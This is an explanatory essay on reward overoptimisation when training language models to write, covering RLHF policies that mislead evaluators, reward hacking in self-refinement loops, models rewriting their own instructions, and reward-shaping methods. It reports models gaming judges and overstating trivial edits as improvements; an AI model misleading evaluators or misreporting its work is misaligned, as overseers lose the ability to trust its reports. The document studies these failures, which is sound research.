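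The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF usually teaches a policy to mislead people. But evaluators still approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained, which shows that a policy can learn to mislead people without being told to. The result applies most clearly when a judge can see an argument but not the evidence for it.

People who rate essays often have to judge claims they don't have time to check. Suppose a draft on banning cars cites a figure for traffic deaths in another city. A labeller with three minutes can tell whether the figure supports the argument, but probably won't check whether it is true. A model that invents a more convenient figure would then earn a higher score.

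### Learning from editors

Better judges should help if the faults come from hasty or untrained ones. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trains reward models on edits by expert writers, and reports that professional writers confirmed the models' judgements in a separate check. It also cites Gooding and colleagues, who found that language models often treat good and bad changes to a text as equally acceptable.

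The paper defines good writing mostly as writing without clichés, unnecessary ornament, large numbers of odd words, or a tone that is too sweet or too polished. A reward for removing faults has a natural stopping point, because a text with no clichés can't have fewer. But an essay can have none of these faults and still be dull, and an editor's corrections to a dull essay won't necessarily teach a model to write an interesting one.

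### Learning from expert texts

Editors' time is expensive, and Li and colleagues at Meta wanted to use expert judgement without asking experts for anything new. They took published computer-science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement. LLM judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. With a rubric written by GPT-5.6, the replacement scored higher every time.

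This was partly because the rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results. A section that summarised the whole paper met more of the criteria than a human-written introduction that deliberately left most of that material for later.

Because experts had written the originals, the researchers assumed that the judges were wrong. No human readers compared the two versions. *LitReview Arena* (2026) did have human experts rank literature reviews, and they put the human drafts first. Its automatic judge gave the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, which implies odds of more than 200,000 to one against the human drafts. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts about which drafts covered the important papers, and less well about structure or whether the evidence supported the claims. LLM judges are apparently better at recognising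 what a draft includes than at recognising when leaving something out was a good decision.

To correct their judges, Li and colleagues changed the instructions a language model uses to write rubrics. Another model examined cases where AI text had beaten the expert's, then rewrote the instructions to favour the expert's text for its quality rather than for superficial signs of human authorship. Over seven rounds, the expert's average lead on papers held out from this process rose from −4.2 points to a peak of +2.76. The new rubrics rewarded brevity and keeping to the section's purpose.

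This method labels the human text as better without anyone reading it, so the rubrics could be learning to recognise human authorship. To check this, the researchers sorted the human papers by quality. The humans' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best-written papers, 0.95 for the middle group and 0.37 for the worst, so the rubrics evidently respond to quality. But even the worst group scored higher than GPT-5.6. This could be because GPT-5.6 writes worse sections than weak human authors, or because the rubrics still give some credit for sounding human.

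The researchers next trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to write sections that scored well. They learned one rubric, a set of instructions that produces criteria for each section, and trained the model on it. They then learned a second rubric that targeted the trained model's remaining faults, trained the model on both, and kept a third for testing. The table shows the scores GPT-5.6 gave as judge, on a scale where the human original gets 10.

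| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on rubric 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on rubrics 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Training on the first rubric raised the model's score on that rubric above the human score but made the model much worse on the second. This looks like overoptimisation, even though the rubric came from expert writing. Adding the second rubric to training repaired the damage. The model's score on the third rubric, which wasn't used in training, rose from 8.4 to 9.6, the same as Claude Opus 5.5's.

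Setting the human text at 10 gives the scale a reference point, which ordinary comparisons lack, but how models score relative to it depends on the rubric. On the second rubric, eight of the ten models tested scored above the human text, including Qwen before any training. A developer who planned to stop training when the score reached 10 would not have trained Qwen at all under that rubric, but would still be training it under another.

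The same method worked well for continuing stories, where the model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 and the next best model scored 6.8. It worked poorly for Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 and GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect that the judge used in training was too weak for that task. They also found side effects that the rubrics didn't penalise. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts, and semicolons became about ten times as common. A small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation cut the average to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

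### Thirty-eight human judgements

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced in September 2026 that the group had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence for this is 38 judgements, all made by the researchers. In 18 blind comparisons of sections that the trained and untrained versions of Qwen wrote for the researchers' own papers, they preferred the trained version 16 times. In the other 20 comparisons, which were of story continuations, they preferred it 19 times.

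If the two versions were equally good, a result as lopsided as 16 to 2 in favour of the trained one would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so the researchers' preference is probably real. But they had designed the training and knew which faults it was meant to remove, and other readers might have cared about different ones. They also never compared the trained model's writing with the human originals. Their judgements show that Qwen improved from a weak start, but not that the problem is solved. Li and colleagues describe the human checks as small and preliminary, and say the trained model's sections were not perfect.

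### Human judgement as the source of the problem and the check on it

People's approval helped produce the long answers, the flattery and, under unusual conditions, the persuasive wrong answers. A developer might conclude that training should rely less on people. Li and colleagues make a version of this argument, saying that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings can't reliably recognise expert writing.

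The automatic judges did no better without human guidance. They preferred AI-written sections to expert ones and gave human literature reviews an implausibly low rating. In each case, the researchers could detect the fault only because they had human writing or human rankings to compare with the judge's verdict. Even the repaired rubrics depend on human experts, whose papers and novels supply the standard.

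Human judgements can both cause over-optimisation and reveal it, because the judgements that do each usually come from different people in different conditions. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update partly measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had been trained on the same kind of click. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up clicks would do well in such a trial. The expert testers, who spent much longer with the model and judged it by their own sense of how it should behave, did notice something wrong.

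Expertise alone doesn't make a check reliable. Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators for skill and paid them more for correct answers, but the trained models still misled them within three minutes. A useful check needs readers who have enough time, can see the evidence, and whose earlier verdicts have not served as the reward. If developers train on the experts' verdicts, the policy can learn what pleases experts too, and developers will need fresh judgements to find out whether it has.

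Such checks take a lot of reading. Suppose independent experts compared the trained Qwen's sections with the human originals and chose each about half the time. With 38 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way, so the result would be consistent with the model losing two times out of three. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 380 comparisons, each by someone who knows the paper's subject well. With little extra work, the same experts could also say whether they would accept each section as it stands, which would set a threshold for acceptable quality that comparisons can't provide.

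## Whether a trained model knows when a draft is finished

A user can ask a language model whether a draft is acceptable as it stands, just as a developer might ask an expert. Suppose the user pastes in the essay on cars, asks the model to improve it, and repeats the request with each new version. If the model eventually returns the text unchanged, or replies that the essay needs no more work, it has stopped in sense 4.

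A trained model can say that a draft is finished, even though the gradient steps that pushed it towards higher scores on essays need never have reached a stopping point. The lack of a stopping point in training does not mean that the finished model will always find something to improve. The finished model is only sampling replies, and "This is ready to hand in" is a possible one. How likely it is depends on how such replies scored in training.

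In this example with invented scores, the training prompts include requests for revision. For a good draft that scores 1.2, the policy returns the text unchanged once and rewrites it three times, and the rewrites score 1.0, 0.9 and 1.5. The average is 1.15, so leaving the draft alone has an advantage of +0.05 and becomes slightly more likely. For a poor draft that scores 0.2, with rewrites at 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, the average is 0.65, and leaving it alone has an advantage of −0.45. Over many such prompts, the policy would learn to rewrite poor drafts and leave good ones alone. But if the reward model gives longer texts higher scores and the rewrites are always longer, the policy would learn from the same kind of training to rewrite everything.

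### Searching for a better draft without training

Sampling can still be part of a search for higher scores, as in best-of-n or a revision loop. These searches affect only the current conversation, whereas a training step affects every later prompt. In a revision loop, the model reads its last draft, perhaps with comments and a mark, and writes the next one. Each draft builds on the last, unlike the samples in best-of-n, so a fault that enters in round two can still be there in round five.

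If R stands for one round of revision, the loop is

next draft = R(current draft)

and a fixed point is a text that R returns unchanged. Being a fixed point says nothing about quality. A program that always returned its input would make every essay a fixed point, including the worst ones. Sampling complicates the definition too, because a model may leave a text alone on one attempt and alter it on the next. If it leaves a text alone 90% of the time, the chance that the text survives five rounds untouched is only 59%.

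### Essays revised for a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a revision loop on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loop started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model acted as the judge, which marked the essay out of ten against a rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy acted as the author and rewrote the essay in response. Each essay went through five rounds. The judge and the author could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four versions of the experiment and 92 chains of drafts per model.

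Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities marked the drafts using the same rubric. Three people read each draft, and nobody read two drafts from the same chain, so a reader couldn't reward a draft for improving on the previous one. Another copy of the model also marked each draft in isolation, without seeing the conversation that produced it.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human readers gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the readers' and levelled off, while the readers' marks stalled and then fell. This resembles overoptimisation in training, although no parameters changed. Marks from the copy of the judge that saw one draft at a time stayed close to the readers', so using a language model as a judge wasn't enough to cause the gap.

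The gap was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger when both saw three rounds instead of one. It was no longer statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way.

Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which GPT-3.5's judge and the human readers both recorded improvement throughout. On depth, detail and style, the readers saw either no further gain or a decline after the first revision. The pattern was weaker for GPT-4. Its judge was also too generous, but the human marks rose in the later rounds.

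The loop always ran for five rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether either model would have stopped. However, one published GPT-3.5 chain, for an essay about a student who learns to lead a school choral speaking team, contains an accidental test. Across five criteria, the judge gave the original 29 marks out of 50, the first revision 38 and the second 43. Its comments on the second revision were all favourable, and the author model then returned the essay word for word.

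The judge then gave the identical text 40, taking off two marks for detail and one for depth, and asked for more. The author added two sentences of general reflection on leadership and cut the student's joke about the team reaching the top three. This version got 43 and only praise, yet the author added another sentence about leadership, and the mark fell back to 40. One example can't establish a pattern, but here the author did reach a fixed point, and the loop restarted because the judge gave the same text a different mark.

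### Abstracts that stop changing

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, ran a revision loop without a judge. They gave GPT-5.5 the title and abstract of a machine-learning conference paper and asked for a clearer, more concise version with the same content. They then gave it the result with the same instructions, ten times in all. They didn't show it scores or earlier versions.

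An abstract counted as settled once two rounds in a row each changed less than 2% of the text and altered the word count by less than 3%. The loop ran at the usual temperature and at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely token.

| | 2025 abstracts, usual temperature | 2025 abstracts, temperature 0 | 2020 abstracts, temperature 0 |
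|---|---|---|---|
| Number of abstracts | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Settled within ten rounds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average rounds to settle | 2.42 | 1.38 | 1.67 |
| Returned unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Returned unchanged in round ten | 56% | 92% | 80% |

Every abstract settled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained model must always look for something better. But at the usual temperature, settling didn't mean that the model had finished. It returned 47 of the 50 abstracts unchanged at some point, then altered 19 of those in round ten, the last. Even at temperature 0, it did this to four abstracts, which a perfectly repeatable process could not do.

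Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average size of the edits at the usual temperature. With t counting the rounds from zero, the share of the text that changes is about

0.0585 × exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% each round, so the curve falls from 6.6% to 3.0% to 1.6% over the first three rounds. The second term doesn't shrink. In a 1,500-character abstract, it amounts to about ten characters a round, enough to swap a word or two. These swaps continue indefinitely, but they look more like random variation than a search for better wording.

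The instructions also encouraged the model to stop by telling it to make only genuine improvements, keep any sentence that was already optimal, and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing and synonyms. They also barred it from changing any claim, method or result. A request to make an essay on cars more persuasive would leave far more room for revision, and the researchers caution that results may differ for creative writing.

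At temperature 0, the first revision changed only about 6% of the text on average, and later changes were smaller, so each abstract probably settled near where it began. This doesn't establish the claim that the process ends at an equilibrium the model prefers. To test that claim, one could start with several drafts of the same abstract, some of them bad, and see whether they end up alike.

The evidence that the settled abstracts were better comes from another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth version every time and found no loss of meaning. The average conciseness score it gave rose from 3.9 out of 5 for the originals to 4.2 after one revision and 5.0 after ten. The last increase is surprising because the abstracts settled after about 1.4 rounds on average. Either some small late edits mattered a great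 deal, or Gemini tended to favour the last version. Wu and colleagues don't report hiding the order of the versions, and no human readers compared them.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In both of those experiments, the model could stop only by returning the text unchanged. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an explicit way to signal that they had finished. Each model wrote and revised its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. In each round, it could draft new instructions, test them in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt a draft or declare that no further change would help. Like essay writing, this is a subjective task.

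The task had three versions. One set no goal, one asked the model to make itself happier, and one asked it to create a better version of itself. All three told the model that stopping was acceptable. Each model did each version three times, for 54 runs in total, normally limited to 20 rounds each.

| Model | Runs declared finished | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% |
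| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% |

The two Claude models stopped after about three rounds on average. All six models started from assistant behaviour that Stroganov attributes to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences. The results ranged from 100% down to 11%, so that kind of training doesn't always produce a model that keeps seeking improvements. The experiment doesn't show what caused the difference, because the companies' training data and hidden default instructions differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

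Stroganov's main conclusion is that stopping depends more on the model than on the task. The clearest evidence is that the Claude models always stopped and GPT-4o almost never did. But the task mattered a great deal for the others. Across the non-Claude models, 9 of the 12 runs with no goal ended with a declaration, compared with 3 of 12 for happiness and 1 of 12 for improvement. An outside limit on text length cut off Grok-4's three improvement runs after 18 or 19 rounds. A request to become better seems to make some models less likely to say that they are good enough, and a user who asks for a better essay makes the same kind of request.

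Models that reject more of their own drafts also seem more likely to stop. This is partly because of how rejections are counted. A model that declares itself finished has usually just written drafts that it didn't adopt, which count as rejections, while a run that reaches the limit ends with an adopted draft. Gemini-3 Pro is an exception to the pattern: it rejected 43.8% of its drafts but finished only two runs.

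### Different ways of not stopping

Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs by hand past the limit of 20 rounds to see whether the model would eventually stop on its own. After 101 rounds, it still hadn't declared itself finished. The instructions stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, while about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Between versions 49 and 50, the model kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and described the change as a significant improvement.

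In its improvement runs, Grok-4 mostly added to a text that otherwise changed little. In one round, it only inserted "health literacy" into a list, and described the change as "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1's instructions in the same task grew from about 800 words to about 2,400.

In one happiness run, Gemini-3 Pro kept changing its character and explaining what was wrong with the previous one. It was a Gardener in version 11, a Weaver in version 14, a Gardener again in version 15 and a Weaver again in version 19. The model could reject its last choice each time and still return to an earlier one, like the editor who followed majority votes from B to A to C and back to B.

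In a happiness run, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first lengthened its instructions from 269 words to 371, then cut them to 188, 73, 50 and finally eight, at which point it stopped. Cutting whatever seems unnecessary has to end when nothing is left to cut, but a model can always add another virtue to a list. A model's idea of improvement can therefore affect whether it stops, even if it is no better at judging quality.

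### Whether the changes were improvements

To check whether the changes had any effect, Stroganov took test questions that the models had set themselves in the improvement runs. The same model answered each question once under the old instructions and once under the new ones. It then judged the two answers twice, in opposite orders, without being told which was which. A verdict counted only if it was the same both times. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available.

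| Model | New instructions better | Old instructions better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 chose its old instructions over its new ones more than twice as often as the reverse. The judge often rated answers written under the newer, longer instructions as wordier and less concrete. During the run, however, the model had adopted each change as an improvement.

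The absence of apparent preferences in GPT-4o's row may reflect how GPT-4o judges more than whether its changes had any effect. Random guessing would have produced matching verdicts, and so an apparent preference, in about ten of the 20 comparisons. It would produce no matches only about once in a million tries. GPT-4o must have chosen according to the position of the answers, so it could have missed a real difference. Stroganov acknowledges that the audit measures whether a model can perceive a change in its own answers, not whether the change is good. The small edits between versions 49 and 50 are better evidence that the long run was mostly rewording.

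The audit also provides little evidence about whether the Claude models stopped at the right time. Most of their wins came from the first round, which compared new instructions with none. Only six comparisons tested their later changes. Two favoured the new version, two favoured the old one, and two had no consistent verdict. The models may have stopped because further changes no longer helped, but six comparisons are weak evidence for this. Stroganov notes that the method provides almost no information about models that stop early, since they leave so few changes to examine.

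A declaration can sound better founded than it is. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after testing 19 scenarios and wrote that recognising when to stop was itself an important capability. The Claude models did test more than the others, with 14 to 18 conversations per round on average, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. But none of the models' 631 notes on the improvement runs considered that a result might be due to chance, and none of the models repeated a test to check. Claude stopped on the same kind of evidence that led the others to continue. (Stroganov discloses that Claude helped to write the paper, although a program recorded the results.)

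A fairer test of whether a model knows when to stop would use a mixture of essays that human readers had already accepted or rejected. A model that left the accepted essays alone and kept revising the rejected ones, rather than habitually stopping after two rounds, would show some ability to judge. None of the three experiments did this. Pan and colleagues required revisions, Wu and colleagues started with published abstracts, and Stroganov's models started from scratch.

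### Rewarding a revision only when it helps

The decision to stop can also be made outside the model. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) proposes weighing the expected improvement from another round against its cost. Training can also change how much a model revises by itself. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. These models often check and correct their work on mathematics problems, but on writing tasks they mostly plan and rarely check or revise.

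Thinking first hardly improved the models' writing. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, scored 79.1 on a writing benchmark, and the non-thinking version scored 78.2. On a mathematics competition, the scores were 73.9 and 24.6. Despite extensive training, the models tended to keep their first attempt when they wrote, which is almost the opposite of being unable to stop revising.

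Liu and colleagues first created 3,000 examples of revision for a model to imitate. One model wrote an answer, a judge scored it against a rubric, and the first model rephrased the judge's comments as its own thoughts, such as "Wait, I found that...", before revising. The process ended when the answer reached a target score, such as 8 out of 10 for general quality, or after three rounds. The examples therefore showed the model when to stop as well as how to revise. But they left out revisions that failed to raise the score, so the model got no practice at trying a change and discarding it.

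Reinforcement learning followed. An LLM judge compared the final answer with a good reference answer and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It also examined every passage in the thinking where the model identified a problem and proposed a solution. Such a passage earned +1 if the problem was real, the solution fitted the rubric and the final answer carried it out, and −1 if any of these conditions failed. If the answer at least tied with the reference, the total reward was

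0.25 × answer score + 0.75 × average score of the revision passages

and if it lost, the reward was zero.

If a model has made two useful revisions and its answer ties with the reference, its reward is 0.875, made up of 0.125 for the tie and 0.75 for the revised passages. A pointless third revision lowers the average for the passages from 1 to a third, which reduces the reward to 0.375. A useful third revision leaves the average at 1, so it adds 0.125 if it turns the tie into a win and nothing otherwise. If a third revision has an 80% chance of being useful, it lowers the expected reward for the passages by 0.1, so it is worth attempting only if it would turn the tie into a win more than 80% of the time.

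The reward is zero while the answer is worse than the reference, so the formula favours revising until the answer is as good as the reference and then, in most cases, stopping. It is an example of a learned reward, optimised by gradient steps, that discourages endless revision on a subjective task.

The trained model behaved roughly as the formula predicts. It wrote about 20% less thinking than a model trained only on the final comparison, and scored slightly higher on the writing benchmark (83.8 versus 82.2). On a measure of how useful its revisions were, scaled from −1 to +1, it scored 0.805, while the other model scored 0.660. That measure used the same criteria as the training reward, so some improvement is unsurprising. The researchers didn't test whether the model would leave a finished essay alone when a user asked for changes.

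The quality of the habit depends on the judge that trained it. In a sample of 100 cases, three human experts agreed with about 90% of the judges' assessments, but they were reviewing the judges' marks and reasons, which makes agreement easier. No human readers compared the trained models' writing.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the revisions that had helped on the writing benchmark. About 10% met a requirement that the draft had missed, 20% corrected a factual or logical error, and 70% improved general qualities such as clarity, coherence and depth. A draft eventually runs out of missed requirements and errors, but a judge's feedback can nearly always call for more depth, as the feedback from GPT-3.5's judge did on the choral speaking essay. For most of these revisions, the stopping point therefore depends on how much depth the judge has learned to accept.

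## Ways to build in a stopping point

A judge that stops rewarding extra depth beyond a certain level gives a model a stopping point by accident. Engineers can also build one in deliberately, but every method requires something that comparisons between drafts don't provide, such as new judgments from readers, a reference essay to measure against, or a penalty for each new draft.

### Halting when readers see no more improvement

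The most direct remedy is to collect new human ratings at intervals during training and stop the run when the ratings decline. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues describe this as simple but expensive in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). It deals with stopping in sense 3, the peak of true quality, and engineers don't need to know why the score and quality have diverged.

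Human checks are expensive mostly because their results are noisy. Suppose that at every check, readers compare 200 pairs of essays, each with one from the current policy and one from the policy at the previous check. Even if the policy is still improving and readers prefer its new essays 53% of the time, those essays will win fewer than half the comparisons in about 18% of checks. An engineer who stops training at the first loss has an 86% chance of stopping too early within ten checks, which take 2,000 comparisons. Waiting for three losses in a row cuts that chance to about 4%, but the run then continues for three checks past the peak, and the engineer has to go back to a saved copy of the policy.

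Careful counting doesn't help if the readers are wrong. An engineer who relied on Wen and colleagues' evaluators would have kept training. Stopping also leaves the objective unchanged, so if someone resumed the run, the updates would continue past the peak.

### Holding each score at its turning point

Developers often add several scores together, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each score can stop tracking quality at a different point, so no single time to stop training suits them all. Moskovitz and colleagues address this by finding that point for each score and training the policy to reach it but not go beyond it.

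The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured how closely the wording matched a line that a person had written. The other measured whether the line had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other measures of lexical quality and diversity as a proxy for true quality. When they trained on either score alone without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell. Because the two scores were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the values at which the average peaked when each score was used alone. The researchers estimated the best pair by fitting a surface to the results of all the runs.

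Their most successful method reverses the usual objective by keeping the policy as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each score to equal its turning point. Training adjusts the weight on each score, making it positive to raise a score that is below its turning point and negative to lower one that has overshot. This method beat ordinary training with the same number of preliminary runs, and it remained more stable when the researchers trained for three times as long.

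The targets had to be accurate. When they were 10% too low, quality rose quickly and then levelled off below its best, and when they were 10% too high, the policy overoptimised. Finding good targets requires measurements of true quality, as does early stopping. A version that searches for the targets during a single run saves computation but still needs these measurements.

Neither of the two scores came from people's comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a learned reward model, using a gold model to find the turning point. It repeats the search several times and keeps the most conservative result. Judging by the results with targets 10% too low, this caution probably lowers quality somewhat.

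In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object that constraints on the policy also hold back useful improvement. They prefer to change how much the optimisation relies on the scores. They assume that the scores for a prompt may be wrong by up to some total amount, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the corrected scores.

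Suppose only two essays are possible and their scores are off by at most 1 point in total. If one essay leads by 0.3, the optimal policy is to write it 65% of the time, and if it leads by 1 or more, to write it every time. When two essays score almost equally, the optimum is therefore a mix of both, even without a KL penalty. In tests scored by a held-out gold reward model, again a stand-in for people, the method's best version peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for proximal policy optimisation. Engineers still have to decide how wrong the scores might be.

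### A ceiling on the score

Suppose readers would prefer one essay to a decent reference essay 99% of the time, and another essay 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice a difference between the two. But on the Bradley-Terry scale the second leads the first by 2.3 points, and at λ = 1 the optimal policy multiplies its odds relative to the first by ten. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this example to argue that a Bradley-Terry score is a poor measure of how much a draft is worth. They replace it with

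log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))))

where r_ref is the score of a reference draft for the same prompt. This is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the new draft to the reference, and it can never exceed zero. With this reward, the second essay's odds rise by a factor of only 1.01.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability itself as the reward, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The S-shaped function that converts the raw score into this probability is called the sigmoid. The table shows how much reward a draft gains from one extra point of raw score.

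| Lead over the reference draft | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −3 to −2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| From −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| From 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| From 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under the log-sigmoid, improving a poor draft from −3 to −2 adds about 80 times as much reward as improving a good one from 4 to 5. The sigmoid adds little reward for improvements at either end. Fu and colleagues accept this because training starts from the reference model, so most leads over it begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

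The ceiling also changes which policy is best. In the earlier example with three possible drafts, scoring 1, 2 and 5, the best policy at λ = 0.25 wrote the unusual draft more than 99.9% of the time. If the log-sigmoid replaces the raw score and the polished draft is the reference, the best policy at the same λ writes the plain draft 12% of the time, the polished one 60% and the unusual one 27%. However, the unusual draft still has the highest reward, and at λ = 0.05 the best policy again writes it more than 99.9% of the time.

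Wang and colleagues tested their version on a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, using people's comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. The policy trained on it was also less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

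The result depended on the reference. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and set the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores. If the reference is too low, every draft is near the ceiling and the model stops learning too soon. If it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the raw score, as expected when the scores have no meaningful zero.

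The transformation also changes how rewards combine when an essay has to be good in two ways. Suppose readers prefer one draft to the reference 90% of the time on argument and 90% on accuracy, and prefer another 99% of the time on argument but only 45% on accuracy. The two drafts' raw scores add up to the same total, so the second draft's stronger argument makes up for its weaker accuracy. The log-sigmoid rewards favour the first draft by a factor of 1.8 at λ = 1, because their sum measures whether a draft is good on both counts.

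### Where the ceiling helped and where it didn't

Fu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with several versions of the reward. After one pass through the data, they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained model with the starting model, adjusting for length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped around a running average | 0.0% |
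| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The clipped reward's ceiling was one standard deviation above the running average, so it rose with the policy's scores. Training on the log-sigmoid worked far better than training on the raw score but still left the policy slightly worse than it began, so Wang and colleagues' favourable results seem to depend on the setting.

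Fu and colleagues attribute the sigmoid's success to steadier training. Very large rewards are hard for the separate model that estimates expected scores to learn, and its mistakes then lead to overly aggressive updates. The location of the sigmoid's optimum can't explain the success, because the KL weight in this experiment was 0.005, so weak that the best policy under the sigmoid would also write almost only the highest-scoring drafts.

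They also found that engineers could use the ceiling to decide when to stop training. Unlike a raw reward, the sigmoid reward levels off, and in these runs the win rate was still high when it did. The plateau means only that the reward model's scores predict the policy will beat the reference drafts nearly every time, so the essays may not be very good if those drafts are weak.

The evidence has other limits. Two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of responses and preferred the trained policy 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. But the pairs came from all stages of training, so this doesn't show that quality peaks near the plateau. On one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, the raw reward caused no collapse and the sigmoid helped little. Fu and colleagues say the method has a limited effect on the best quality a run reaches. It mainly keeps quality high for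 longer, so exactly when training stops matters less.

### GRPO's division removes the ceiling

The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no separate model of expected scores for large rewards to destabilise. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which may be another reason.

Suppose four essays lead the reference by 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 points. Their sigmoid rewards are 0.982, 0.984, 0.985 and 0.987. Subtracting the average leaves advantages of at most 0.0024 in size, about sixty times smaller than the raw scores would give. Dividing by the standard deviation turns them into −1.38, −0.40, 0.49 and 1.30. The raw scores would have given −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the division removes almost all of the effect of the sigmoid's ceiling.

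Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives one framework's default as a millionth. A saturated reward stops contributing only when its spread is small compared with that constant. For essays spaced 0.1 apart, the constant would not halve the advantages until the lead reached about 11.6 points. At that lead, the reward model predicts that more than 99.999% of readers would choose the essay over the reference.

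A ceiling can therefore slow GRPO down only if engineers stop dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops this division and trains on scores between 0 and 1. Even without the division, the optimiser may restore some of the lost step size.

### Accepting the first draft that passes

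The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually take the first option that meets a standard they have set, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. An operator could do this with essays by generating drafts until one scores above a threshold, and accepting that draft whether it barely passes or scores far higher. If 5% of drafts pass, this takes 20 drafts on average.

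Engineers could use a threshold in training too, by giving a reward of 1 to every draft that passes and 0 to the rest. An essay prompt would then behave like an arithmetic problem, and the updates would stop once every draft in a group passed. Training would not push the policy to improve a passing draft, but the policy would also learn the easiest way to pass, even if that meant exploiting the judge's mistakes.

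*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea while a model is writing. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one main score and requires the others only to reach a threshold. When a draft is comfortably above a threshold, the weight on that score falls to zero, so it no longer affects the choice of words. To support this, the paper scored a chatbot's responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so pushing the score higher would have gained little.

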